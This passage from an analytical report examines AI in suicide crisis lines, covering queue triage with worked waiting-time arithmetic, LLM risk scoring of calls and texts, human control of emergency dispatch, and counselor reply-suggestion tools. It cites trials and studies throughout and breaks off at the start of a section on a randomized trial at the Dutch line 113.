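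*Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) is a more careful before-and-after study with less dramatic results. It followed a support forum for young Australians for several years, during which software began sorting posts into four levels of urgency and showing moderators a to-do list. The median time to answer a crisis post fell from 2 hours 23 minutes to 29 minutes. But after the researchers accounted for how many moderators and members were online, the software made no significant difference to how quickly crisis posts were answered, although it did speed up replies at the other three levels. The share of crisis posts that moderators answered rose by only one percentage point, from about 81 percent. The analysis included just 739 crisis posts, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results suggest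 that some of the apparent effect of triage comes from having more people on duty.

### What triage does to the wait

If 20 of 1,000 contacts came from people at imminent risk, a model with 86 percent sensitivity, as at Crisis Text Line, and an assumed specificity of 90 percent would flag 17 of those 20 people and 98 of the other 980. About 15 percent of the 115 flags would be correct, and three people at imminent risk would stay in the ordinary queue.

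To see how long everyone waits, let ρ be the share of their time that counselors spend in conversations, and ρ₁ the share they spend in flagged ones. Let W₀ be the average time a new arrival would wait for a counselor if nobody else were in the queue. Queueing theory then gives these average waits:

- in order of arrival, W₀ / (1 − ρ)
- for flagged contacts, with triage, W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)
- for unflagged contacts, with triage, W₀ / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

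The formulas assume that contacts arrive at random at a steady rate, and that flagged and unflagged conversations have the same average length and the same random spread. They also assume that each counselor handles one contact at a time, that counselors never break off a conversation for someone more urgent, and that nobody leaves the queue.

Suppose counselors are busy 90 percent of the time and, when contacts are answered in order of arrival, the average wait is 10 minutes, slightly less than the wait for people texting 988 when waits were at their worst. Then W₀ is 1 minute. Flagged contacts are 11.5 percent of the total, so they take up 0.115 × 0.9, or about 0.104, of counselors' time. On average, a flagged person waits 1 / 0.896, or about 1.1 minutes, and everyone else waits about 11.2 minutes.

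The line could lower the threshold to miss fewer people. If this raised sensitivity to 95 percent and cut specificity to 60 percent, the model would flag 411 contacts, 19 of them correctly.

| | Order of arrival | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts flagged | none | 115 | 411 |
| Positive predictive value | – | 15% | 5% |
| People at imminent risk whom the model misses | – | 3 | 1 |
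| Average wait if flagged | – | 1.1 min | 1.6 min |
| Average wait if not flagged | 10 min | 11.2 min | 15.9 min |
| Average wait of the 20 at imminent risk | 10 min | 2.5 min | 2.3 min |

Either threshold greatly shortens the wait for most people at risk. The lower one moves two more of them out of the slow queue, but 17 of the others wait slightly longer and the last waits almost 16 minutes. On average, the 20 people at risk wait about 14 seconds less than under the stricter threshold, while 589 people wait nearly five minutes longer.

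The average wait over all 1,000 contacts is 10 minutes in each column because, under these assumptions, triage only moves waiting from one person to another. Hiring more counselors reduces the total. About 17 counselors holding 30-minute conversations would produce the 10-minute wait in the example. With 18, the same formula gives an average of about 4.5 minutes, and with 19 about 2.3 minutes, which the best triage in the table achieves only for people at imminent risk. A slightly understaffed line may benefit more from two extra counselors than from any triage model.

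If four times as many contacts arrived during a surge, the ordinary queue would keep growing until the surge ended, because those 17 counselors could not keep up. Flagged people would still wait only about three minutes on average, provided that the model flagged the same share as before. Sorting the queue helps most during a surge, since no line can quadruple its staff overnight. Sorting also explains how Crisis Text Line could answer high-risk texters in under a minute after the election. High-risk people the model fails to flag are in the most danger during a surge, since their turn may never come.

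### How real queues differ from the formula

In *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation*, Chiang, Law and Yip estimated how long users of Open Up, a 24-hour text service for young people in Hong Kong, were willing to wait. The average was about four minutes, with 3.5 for new users and 5.3 for returning users. If patience followed the pattern they assumed, only about one user in 16 would still be waiting after 11 minutes. The formula, which assumes that nobody leaves, therefore overestimates waiting times and doesn't count the people who give up. If the triage model misses someone at risk, a slower queue may mean that they never speak to anyone, especially if they are new to the service.

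Conversations with high-risk people also take longer, averaging 92 minutes at Open Up compared with 50 for low-risk ones. This barely affects the example, because most of the flagged contacts are false alarms whose conversations are of ordinary length. It would matter more if most of the model's flags were correct, since most flagged conversations would then last nearly twice as long as low-risk ones.

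People also don't arrive at a steady rate. The charity spunout, which runs Ireland's Text About It service, reports in *250,000 Conversations* (2026) that 44 percent of the service's conversations take place between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m. If a line with that pattern spread its staff evenly over the day and kept them 90 percent busy on average, it would receive nearly 1.6 times as much work during those six hours as it could handle. Demand also varies from day to day. Text About It averages 135 conversations a day but had 654 on October 6, 2020, when nationwide Covid restrictions began. Over the five years the report covers, it still connected 86 percent of texters within five minutes, mostly through volunteers.

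Because of such patterns, researchers who study crisis lines tend to simulate the queue one contact at a time instead of using a formula. In *A Call Center Model for Online Mental Health Support*, de Boer, Mérelle and colleagues built a simulation of the Dutch crisis line 113 from the times of about 250,000 chats and 175,000 phone calls. They rejected Erlang C, the standard call-center formula and the basis of the order-of-arrival calculation above, because it is inaccurate when callers hang up. A refined version, Erlang A, accounts for hanging up but not for triage or the time counselors need before and after a conversation. The simulation gave counselors an average of two minutes to recover after each contact. Its average phone wait was around 80 seconds, the same as the real one, though the researchers had to rely on staff estimates of callers' patience and counselors' recovery time.

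At 113, people do the triage. A trained worker handles up to five new chats at once, checks whether each person has come to the right service or needs emergency care, and judges how experienced a counselor the chat needs. About half of the chats go on to a counselor during the day, and fewer at night. Chats that go on to a counselor take priority over phone calls.

Screening out chats saves time in a way that reordering them cannot. A chat spends 19 minutes in triage on average, but a worker handling a full load of five at a time spends only about four minutes of work on each. A chat that goes on to a counselor takes another 34 minutes, and the counselor may save most of that time when the triage worker correctly ends a prank or directs someone to a better service. Software could make the same decisions faster, but a mistake would be far worse than a wrong place in the queue, because the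 person would lose the conversation altogether. That is a strong reason to let software reorder the queue but leave decisions to turn people away to a human.

### Staffing and sorting in Hong Kong

Open Up has tried both hiring and automated triage. New hires and more marketing made a negligible difference to the share of visitors who got through, perhaps because of when people gave up. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, 46 percent of those who gave up did so between 7 p.m. and midnight, so counselors who worked at other times could not help them.

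In the simulation of November 2020, 15 counselors over four shifts reached 37 percent of visitors, close to the actual 38 percent. Adding nine counselors, mainly when people were giving up, raised this to 55 percent. Once 64 percent of visitors were reached, extra staff made almost no difference. A quarter of visitors never accepted the terms of service, so even a perfect service would have reached only about 75 percent.

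Cheaper changes helped a little. Open Up's system kept people in the queue after they had left, and counselors had to open each of these dead chats and fill in a survey before closing it. Removing these chats raised the share by 4 percentage points. Shortening the average conversation to 40 minutes raised it by 3 points, although shorter conversations could easily be worse for the people being helped.

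The automated triage used a chatbot to ask users about their own risk before they joined the queue. It rated 30 percent of its cases as high-risk or in crisis, while counselors put only 1 percent of the cases they screened in those groups. Spot checks found that some users were exaggerating to get a counselor sooner, and the service suspended the chatbot in November 2019. In the worked example, flagging 30 percent of contacts would raise the wait for everyone else, the users who answered honestly, to nearly 14 minutes.

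Models that read free text are harder to fool than a questionnaire, but people still have an incentive to try. Once people believe that certain words get a faster answer, some will use them, and a few may be so desperate that it would be wrong to call it cheating. Changing the model often makes this harder, and a shorter queue gives people less reason to do it.

### When software answers first

Some services are considering having an AI system talk to each caller first and decide who goes on to a counselor. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) suggests routing by preference, so that people who are willing to talk to an AI could do so and move to a human if necessary. Software that replies to people in crisis changes the queue and also raises safety questions that go well beyond it.

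*When AI Listens First* (2026) studies these effects in a mathematical model of a helpline. Every caller starts with an LLM, which estimates risk and offers emotional support. Some callers then join a queue for human counselors, and they may leave while they wait. The main result is that improving the AI's triage or conversation does not always improve the helpline.

An AI that recognizes more high-risk callers can lengthen the queue, because it passes more people to the same number of counselors. Some callers then leave, possibly including people whom a less sensitive AI would also have passed on and who would then have got through. A more engaging AI can have a similar effect if it keeps more people on the line and they all join the same queue. In both cases the software has improved, but the service still has too few counselors.

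The paper also considers how developers should divide their effort between triage and emotional support. Under fairly mild conditions, the best choice is to put all of it into one or the other, depending on how effective each one is and how much they reinforce each other. This result comes from a simplified model of a helpline and depends on quantities, such as callers' patience, that few lines have measured. I would not use it to decide that an AI can do without one of the skills, since a system that recognizes risk but responds coldly may drive away the people it identifies as at risk. In practice, the result is a reason not to buy an AI system on its accuracy alone, before working out how many more people it will send to counselors.

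### The settings that people should own

The most important choice is the model's threshold for flagging a crisis. Clinical leaders at the crisis line should set it, and they should consider waiting times as well as the relative harm of false alarms and missed crises. At Cerebral, a false alarm took up a minute or less of a specialist's time, so 20 false alarms for one crisis was well worthwhile. On a crowded crisis line, a false alarm makes someone else wait longer, and that person may be one the model has missed. A false alarm therefore does almost no harm when a counselor is free but much more at midnight, when the line is busy.

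Vendors can help by reporting how their models perform at several thresholds. For the "suicide" tag at Kids Help Phone, Obadinma and colleagues found a sensitivity of 73 percent and a positive predictive value of 75 percent at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.25, sensitivity rose to 87 percent and the predictive value fell to 63 percent. Their model read whole conversations, and one that reads only opening messages would probably do worse. A crisis line needs figures like these before it can choose a threshold, and it should combine them with its own arrival times and staffing.

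A service also has to decide in advance what to do when the software fails or its flags can no longer be trusted. The obvious fallback is order of arrival, but Open Up's experience shows that the switch needs rehearsing. When the service suspended its chatbot, it also lost the function that removed departed users from the queue, and counselors had to clear those chats by hand. To protect people the model fails to flag, a line can set a maximum wait, after which anyone moves to the front whatever their score. Flagged people then wait a little longer, but the rule limits the harm from a missed case. Crisis Text Line also has counselors watch the queue around the clock, so they can notice a worrying message that the software has ranked low.

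The task most likely to be neglected is checking the people whom the model did not flag. Counselors soon learn about false alarms because they talk to those people. They will also find a person at risk whom the model missed, if that person waits to get through and the counselor asks about suicide. The line can therefore compare each counselor's rating with the model's score with almost no extra work. This comparison leaves out people who leave the queue before reaching a counselor. Their messages may be the only evidence that remains, so a trained person should read a sample of messages from unflagged people who left every week.

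The sample has to be large. In the worked example, only about 3 of the 885 unflagged contacts are at imminent risk, so a reviewer who picked at random would read roughly 300 before finding one. If the reviewer read 300 and found none, the true share could still be as high as 1 percent, about three times the rate in the example. It makes sense to look first at the people who left after the longest waits and those whose scores fell just below the threshold, and to keep a smaller random sample to find at-risk people outside those groups. This review takes staff time that the line could otherwise spend answering people, and its triage budget should include that time.

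Checking a model's accuracy for particular groups takes longer still. Swaminathan and colleagues found a sensitivity of 98 percent among patients aged 18 to 21, who may use different slang. But that group had sent only about 40 crisis messages in the month, and the true figure could have been as low as 87 percent. A line that serves several languages or mostly teenagers would need many months of its own data to know whether its model works equally well for all its callers. Until then, a shorter maximum wait protects those callers better than a good average does.

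## Judging risk during the conversation and calling emergency services

Once a counselor has answered, software can read the conversation, or a transcript of it, and estimate how much danger the caller is in. Researchers have built such models from text messages and recorded calls, and have reported high accuracy for several of them. The usefulness of that accuracy depends on what the model was trained to predict. Researchers often use "suicide risk" to mean any of three things: whether the caller talked about suicide, how a counselor rated the caller, or whether the caller later attempted suicide.

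### Three targets with one name

Software may flag different callers depending on whether it is built to detect talk of suicide, imitate operators' risk ratings or predict attempts. *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two callers to a hotline in Beijing. A 13-year-old girl had suicidal thoughts but stated no intent or plan. The operator scored her as low to moderate risk, and she later attempted suicide. A 32-year-old man said he strongly wished to die. The operator scored him as high risk, and follow-up calls found no attempt. Software that detects talk of suicide would flag the man and perhaps the girl, software that imitates operators would flag only the man, and a perfect forecast of attempts would flag only the girl.

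Each target suits a different job. A model that spots mentions of suicide can remind a counselor to ask about it. A model trained on counselors' ratings estimates what a typical counselor at that service would have concluded, which can help a supervisor choose conversations to check. A model trained on later suicide attempts could help decide whom to call back. The decision to send emergency services depends on whether the person will attempt suicide in the next few hours unless someone intervenes, and none of these models is trained to predict that.

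### Matching the counselor's rating

*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used 5,992 text conversations from SafeUT, a crisis service in the western United States whose counselors are clinical social workers. After each conversation, the counselor rated the risk as low (85.3 percent of conversations), moderate (9.3 percent), high (3.5 percent) or emergency referral (2.0 percent). The researchers merged the top three levels into "higher risk", so nearly two-thirds of the conversations the model learned to flag were moderate risk.

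Researchers compared a simple model, which weighs single words and word pairs, with a neural network that was also trained on 120,000 other SafeUT conversations. They scored both by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen higher-risk conversation above a randomly chosen lower-risk one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUCs were similar, 0.88 for the simple model and 0.90 for the neural network, but the simple model caught only 40 percent of the higher-risk conversations, while the neural network caught 62 percent.

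Four reviewers then read the 65 test conversations in which the neural network had disagreed with the counselor. The network had rated 32 of them lower risk than the counselor had, and the reviewers agreed with the network on 15. It had rated the other 33 higher risk, and the reviewers agreed with it on 13 according to the paper's table, though the text implies about 20. Either way, they agreed with the network in roughly half of the disagreements, so it may be more accurate than its scores suggest. But the reviewers read only the disagreements, so they could not find conversations in which the counselor and the network had made the same mistake.

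The review also shows that talk of suicide is a poor substitute for a counselor's risk rating. Counselors had rated all 33 false alarms as lower risk, but suicide came up in 20 of them.

The neural network was given both sides of the finished conversation. A counselor who has decided that someone is in danger asks different questions and starts arranging help, and a model can learn to recognize that reaction. Those clues are missing early in a conversation, when a warning would be most useful. Broadbent and colleagues traced how the score changed from message to message in only three conversations.

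Phone calls add a privacy problem, because a recorded voice identifies the caller. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) addressed this at Lebanon's national lifeline by using software inside the helpline to transcribe calls and remove names and places. Only the edited Arabic transcripts went to the researchers. The risk labels came from five questions on the Columbia scale, a standard interview about suicidal thoughts. A call counted as high-risk if the operator had recorded thoughts of a method, some intent to act, or a specific plan with intent.

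The team fine-tuned LLMs on the Arabic transcripts and on English translations. In a test on 60 calls, the best English model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and raised 6 false alarms. The best Arabic model found 12 and raised 3. With so few high-risk calls, the English model's true sensitivity could be from 67 to 97 percent. High-risk calls made up 30 percent of the sample. If they made up 3 percent, close to the share that 988 centers class as imminent risk, the English model's positive predictive value would fall from 73 to about 16 percent.

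In *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two experts sorted 154 calls to a Chinese hotline into three levels by how badly the crisis had impaired the caller's emotions, behavior and thinking. The model put 80.5 percent of calls in the right level. These levels resemble suicide risk but are not the same, so a crisis line could not use them in place of a suicide assessment. In one example from the paper, a caller with a history of self-harm falls into the lowest level because the caller still attends school and can think clearly.

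| Study | Contacts | What the label records | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and colleagues | 5,992 US text conversations | Counselor's rating, low versus anything higher | About 600 conversations | Sensitivity 62%, specificity 93%, positive predictive value 60% |
| Ma and colleagues | 297 Lebanese calls | Operator's record of a method, intent or plan | 60 calls | English: 89%, 86%, 73%. Arabic: 67%, 93%, 80% |
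| Chiba and colleagues | 154 Chinese calls | Two experts' rating of the crisis, in three levels | All calls, one-fifth at a time | 80.5% of calls in the right level |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,284 Chinese callers | Suicidal act reported in follow-up calls | 46 callers | 90%, 62%, 64% |

All four teams ran their models on stored conversations, not live ones. Chen and colleagues say theirs is not efficient enough to help operators in real time. The triage systems at Crisis Text Line and Cerebral ran live, but they sorted incoming messages and did not assess risk during a conversation.

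### Predicting who will later attempt suicide

Chen and colleagues tried the hardest target. Calls to the Beijing hotline average about an hour, which was too long for the small LLM the team could run on the hospital's own equipment. The software therefore transcribed each call and split it into segments. The LLM then summarized the segments in order, drawing on the previous segment each time. GPT-4, a larger LLM, read the anonymized summaries and a few worked examples and scored the caller's risk.

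In the 46-person test set, 20 callers had a later suicidal act. GPT-4 flagged 18 of them, along with 10 of the other 26. The hotline's 12-item scale did much worse, with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 41 percent. Flagging 60 percent of callers at random would do about as well. However, the published percentages for the scale fit only a group of 37 callers, 15 with a later act and 22 without, so the two methods do not seem to have been tested on quite the same people.

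The test set was also far from typical, since 43 percent of its members went on to a suicidal act. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, give a more realistic figure from the same hotline. They followed 1,656 young people for up to a year. All had planned to act within 72 hours, had attempted suicide in the past two weeks, or were making an attempt around the time of the call. In that year, 278 of them (16.8 percent) had a suicidal act, and seven of those died. If GPT-4 kept its accuracy in that group, only about a third of the people it flagged would go on to a suicidal act. Among all callers, the share would be far smaller.

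The Beijing cohort also helps explain why forecasts for individuals stay weak. The most alarming facts about these callers did little to distinguish their risk. A suicidal act followed for 15.7 percent of those who had planned to act within 72 hours and 17.6 percent of those with a recent or current attempt. Callers with low hope at the start of the call had roughly twice the risk, and those with two or more past attempts had nearly three times the risk. These differences are large enough to guide follow-up, but most callers in either group still had no known suicidal act that year.

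The help callers receive also changes the outcome a model is meant to predict. Callers whose suicidal intent eased during the call had a 44 percent lower risk afterward, though the easing may be partly because some were already recovering. If a model correctly flags someone and a counselor then helps that person through the crisis, the flag will look like a false alarm in the records. A model trained on those records would rate similar callers as fairly safe.

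Follow-up also misses some outcomes. The hotline lost contact with 344 of its 2,000 high-risk callers, and those 344 were more likely to have reported high suicidal intent.

Timing also limits risk prediction. Six of the seven deaths and 60 percent of the first attempts came within a month of the call, but the other attempts were spread over the rest of the year. Drapeau's review of 988 data cites research suggesting that suicide risk can change from minute to minute, which makes a forecast from one conversation go out of date quickly. Drapeau also found no study testing whether 988's criteria of desire, intent and capability predict short-term risk.

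More data has not solved these problems. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records, mostly from health systems. Specificity was typically 91 to 95 percent, but sensitivity ranged from 45 to 82 percent and positive predictive value from 6 to 17 percent. The algorithms did no better than older questionnaires. Spittal and colleagues conclude that they are too inaccurate to decide who gets help first, and recommend assessing every patient's needs instead. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* gives a pooled AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts, but a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when attempts are rare, because AUC does not depend on how common they are.

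### Voice, silence, dialect and indirect speech

A transcript leaves out how something was said. Chiba and colleagues had a speech model add notes such as "trembling voice" or "obvious sobbing" to the transcript before an LLM read it. Without the notes, the system's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 80 to 76. That difference is smaller than the variation between test rounds, so it may be partly luck. A model that used only measurements of the caller's voice scored 47, and an LLM that listened to the audio directly scored 55. In Beijing, the speech models caught callers who later attempted suicide mostly by flagging most callers. One had a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 31 percent.

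There is almost no research on silence in crisis conversations. Ma and colleagues used only calls of five to ten minutes, partly to leave out silent calls and immediate hang-ups. People stopped replying in 25 of the 65 text conversations that Broadbent's reviewers examined. When this happens, a counselor has to decide whether the person has gone to bed or is in danger, and the software has no further words to analyze.

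Dialect causes transcription errors before the risk model runs. The Lebanese callers spoke Levantine Arabic, which differs from the standard written language, and many were crying or talking over the operator. The researchers adapted their speech recognition to the dialect but did not measure how many words it got wrong. The English model did at least as well as the Arabic one, which is encouraging for services in less widely used languages, but this result comes from one helpline and one translation system.

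Suicidal callers are harder to detect when they hint than when they are explicit. The best Lebanese models were better at identifying high-risk calls than calls with a wish to be dead or vague suicidal thoughts, even though high-risk calls were less common. People talk about a plan directly, but they describe a wish to be dead in much the same words as ordinary despair. Missing a hint matters most for callers such as the 13-year-old in Beijing, to whom GPT-4 and the operator gave the same low score. When a caller's words are ambiguous, a direct question is more useful than a better classifier, and the software can prompt the counselor to ask it. Lebanese operators recorded all five answers in only 280 of the 528 calls with usable records, though the interview allows them to skip some questions.

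### How often counselors send help

Emergency services were sent on about 2 percent of calls in Drapeau's data, including 0.8 percent of all calls where the caller had not agreed. If the 0.8 percent rate still held, the roughly 4.5 million calls that 988 answered in fiscal 2025 would have led to between 35,000 and 40,000 involuntary dispatches.

Calls from worried relatives or friends lead to dispatch more often. In mid-2021, centers sent emergency services on 48 percent of the calls in which someone reported another person at imminent risk, and involuntary dispatches outnumbered voluntary ones. Counselors on these calls often have only a second-hand account. The 988 Lifeline advises counselors to try bringing the person at risk into a three-way conversation, or to ask whether the caller can stay with that person.

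Under 988's safety policy, staff should use the least invasive help that will work. Under its guide, an emergency dispatch is voluntary only if the caller asked for it or agreed without pressure. Dispatches for people medically unable to agree count as involuntary, so the number of involuntary dispatches may include people who had lost consciousness as well as people who refused. An attempt in progress does not automatically call for a dispatch. Someone who has taken a step toward suicide may still be willing to talk, and staff must work on that person's safety before requesting a dispatch.

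Many places, though not all, offer less invasive help. NRI (2025), a research group that studies public mental health services, reports that one state's crisis center resolved 78 percent of contacts itself. Mobile crisis teams of mental health workers went to the person in another 21 percent of contacts and resolved 72 percent of those without more intensive care.

Responders also have to find the caller. 988 counselors cannot see a caller's exact location, though CBS News' *Will 988 call the police* reports that in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to trace it. Helpline staff interviewed for *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* said they had been unable to act because the person had not given enough information. Better risk scores would not help in those cases, but a caller who trusts the counselor may share their location.

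### The harm of a false alarm and of a miss

A needless dispatch can send police to someone who asked only to talk. One participant in *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care* described officers who beat and handcuffed him without asking questions, and two others who spoke to him as a frightened person. In the United States, 21 percent of police-involved deaths involve someone with a mental illness or substance use disorder, according to *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support*. The article compares this figure with the share of people who have a serious and persistent mental illness, which is at most 5 percent. That comparison exaggerates the gap because many more people have some form of mental illness or substance use disorder.

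*The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews from people who had been through a mental health crisis. It reports that sending emergency services without consent led to forced hospitalization, violence and lasting psychological harm, and it calls for crisis lines to stop doing this and to stop assessing suicide risk. It is an advocacy report, partly funded by Trans Lifeline, a peer support line that does not call emergency services without consent. The sample is too small to show how common such harm is among millions of callers, but it documents kinds of harm that a dispatch count leaves out.

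Lost trust affects many more people than the dispatches do. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41 percent worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement, and 40 percent worried about being forced to go to a hospital. Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention* argues that this fear also silences people who are not suicidal, because many of the hotline's callers would not discuss even everyday matters without a promise that nobody would call the authorities. A crisis line that let software trigger dispatches would have to tell callers so, and some would probably say less.

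Missing a caller at imminent risk can be fatal. During its silent monitoring in 2003 and 2004, Mishara's team heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Helpers sent emergency services in 6 cases, 8 callers changed their minds, and in 10 cases helpers took no rescue action. The failure to act led the network to write its first rules for imminent risk. In a 2012 study of eight centers, emergency services went to 77 percent of callers with an attempt in progress. Counselors reported the 2012 study's figures themselves, while outside observers listened to the earlier calls, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement. Drapeau told CBS News that he doubted involuntary help could be abolished completely, because some callers are already injured.

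Software that sent emergency services on its own would raise many false alarms. The better Lebanese model wrongly flagged 14 percent of the calls that were not high-risk, while 988 centers now send someone on about 2 percent of all calls.

### Why a named person should decide

One reason to keep this decision with a counselor or supervisor is accountability. Sending emergency services without a person's consent overrides their choice and may expose them to force. 988 Lifeline's guide says that reviewing each case reinforces the accountability this requires. A reviewer can ask a counselor why they gave up on a safety plan, then retrain them or change the center's rules. If a risk score triggers the dispatch, there may be nobody at the center who can explain why the score crossed the threshold.

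The decision to dispatch emergency services also depends on what the counselor can still achieve in the conversation. In fiscal 2021, a group of 38 centers recorded 46,090 calls in which the risk fell enough to make a dispatch unnecessary, compared with 5,570 dispatches. The ratio of eight to one is rough because centers code these outcomes differently, but it suggests that many callers who sound alarming early on can be helped without a dispatch. A model would have to judge how the caller feels now and predict how the rest of the conversation will go.

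The best counterargument is that people also judge risk badly. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarizes a study of 812,114 risk assessments at 12 US hospitals. In emergency departments, clinicians' overall ratings predicted suicide attempts over the next 90 days with an AUC of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Models that used the clinicians' answers to 87 assessment items reached 0.76. In outpatient care, the models raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.87. The spread in dispatch rates between centers suggests that counselors are also inconsistent. They are slow too, since the Beijing scale takes 10 to 15 minutes to complete and a 988 counselor may need a supervisor's approval before requesting help.

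The hospital models are good evidence for giving counselors better tools, but they do not support letting software send the police. Clinicians asked the questions and recorded the answers for these models, so the results show that software can weigh a person's observations better than the person does. Spittal and colleagues, who included the same study in their review, calculated a positive predictive value of 2.2 percent for attempts within 180 days. An alert that is wrong about 98 times in 100 might justify an extra phone call, but it cannot justify an involuntary dispatch.

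Software could make dispatch more consistent, but only by applying one threshold everywhere, which somebody has to choose. A model trained on one center's decisions would spread that center's habits to every other center that used it.

The objection about speed is more serious, because minutes matter once an attempt has begun. But much of the delay comes from the steps around the decision, which software can shorten. It can alert the counselor and a supervisor as soon as a caller mentions having begun an attempt, even if the counselor is busy with another text conversation. While the counselor talks to the caller, it can gather the location details already given, find the nearest mobile crisis team and fill in the 911 request. If the supervisor does not respond within a minute, the alert should go to the next person on a list. A counselor who is sure that an attempt is under way should not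 have to wait for approval.

A fair test of this arrangement would run the model silently beside counselors and record whether the model or the counselor first noticed each suicide attempt in progress. It should also count dispatches made without the caller's consent and check whether those callers contacted the line again. If the software regularly caught attempts that counselors had overlooked, the line should let it interrupt them more often. The record of each dispatch should then state what the caller said, what the counselor tried, who made the decision and whether a score influenced it. 988's template for reviewing dispatches has fields for the first three items but not the fourth.

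## Drafting replies for counselors

Few contacts end in an emergency dispatch, and in the rest, most of the help comes from what the counselor says. On text and chat, the counselor has to write it, often while other people wait for replies. Counselors at the Dutch crisis line 113 commonly say that as a chat gets harder, they take longer to write each reply and sometimes get writer's block.

Software can suggest a reply by searching past conversations for a similar moment and showing what a counselor wrote then (retrieval), or by using an LLM to write a new reply (generation). Developers have concentrated on text, chat and email, where a counselor has at least a few seconds to read a suggestion.

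### Finding a similar moment in past chats

Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2021), in *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*, built a prototype for 113 from 17,773 chats held in 2018. The software first cut each chat into overlapping runs of five messages (messages 1 to 5, then 2 to 6, and so on), which produced nearly 1.3 million segments. It then turned every segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. When a counselor asked for help, the software made an embedding of the last five messages in the live chat and compared it with the stored ones, using a measure called cosine similarity:

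similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The counselor saw the ten closest segments and could open any of them to read in full.

In a test, 24 interns, volunteers and trainees each replied to three simulated chats that broke off at a difficult moment, with two minutes to answer. They had the tool for one chat, written advice from a senior counselor for another and no help for the third. On a scale from −3 (hindering) to 3 (useful), they rated the senior counselor's advice 1.46 on average. The tool averaged −0.21, the same as no help. Opinions of the tool varied widely, so some counselors must have found it useful and others a hindrance.

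Eight experts then read the replies and guessed which kind of help the counselor had received. They could tell replies written with the tool from those written with a senior colleague's advice, but they could not reliably tell either from unaided replies. This gives little evidence that the tool changed what counselors wrote. Poor matching between the tool's chosen segments and the live chat may be part of the reason. Counselors rated how far segments dealt with the same problem as the live chat on a scale of 1 to 7, and gave the tool's choices 3.42 and randomly chosen segments 2.35.

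The prototype averaged the numbers for individual words, so it largely ignored word order and would represent a caller who had left a partner much like a caller whose partner had left. For the next version, the team trained a neural network on 113's own chats to take each word's context into account. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (2025), by Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, describes this version and the randomized trial that tested it.

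The new database held 91,252 possible suggestions from 3,816 chats that callers had rated positively. The counselor saw five at a time, each with the three messages before it. Counselors had already sent every suggestion to a real person, so the tool could not invent harmful advice. It could still offer a poor reply, since callers had rated whole chats and a well-rated chat can contain clumsy messages. Retrieval worked best for short, common messages. When someone described their situation at length, the tool tended to return equally long passages, which took the counselor too long to read.

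The team switched off copy-and-paste so that counselors would put each suggestion into their own words. In the 2021 test, counselors had mostly copied the senior colleague's advice with little or no change.

### Writing a new reply

An LLM writes a reply to the conversation so far by repeatedly adding a likely next word or part of a word. It can respond to a situation unlike any past chat, but nobody has sent its reply to a caller before. General-purpose LLMs also tend to give stock reassurance or direct advice, which trained counselors avoid.

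Developers can correct this with written instructions, or by fine-tuning the model on a crisis line's own conversations. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, fine-tuned a model for Sahar, a volunteer chat line for Hebrew and Arabic speakers that handles more than 50,000 chats a year. They chose 1,000 chats in each language that the counselor had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness, and trained on 800 from each. They trained the model to predict each counselor message from everything written before it, but not to predict the caller's messages. The 800 Hebrew chats produced 12,100 training examples. The model is small enough to train on a single graphics card, which helps a crisis line that wants to keep its conversations on its own computers.

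The fine-tuned model's replies were closer than those of general-purpose models to what Sahar's counselors had written. This is a weak test of quality, since two good counselors may answer the same message differently. The choice of training chats is also questionable because it relied on counselors' ratings of their own work. At 113, the ratings came from callers, who know better whether a chat helped.

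Fluent drafts can also be unsafe in ways that a counselor checking only the tone might miss. *SAGE* (2026) gives two examples from a model with ordinary fine-tuning. In one, a person with suicidal thoughts was home alone, and the draft reflected their feelings well but then moved to close the conversation. In the other, the draft was sympathetic but did not address the clearest sign of danger in the message.

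The *SAGE* system explicitly models the person's state of mind and the counselor's strategy in addition to the text. This raised its score from 0.12 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An older tool, described in *Helping the Helper* (2023), also chose a strategy before it wrote an example reply. Peer counselors used it in practice sessions, and it helped beginners most.

### The randomized trial at 113

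Salmi and colleagues planned to recruit 74 counselors for up to ten shifts each. Forty signed up, but only 15 completed a questionnaire. The researchers then asked counselors to take part at the start of their shifts, which added 33. In the end, 27 counselors had the tool and 21 worked as usual.

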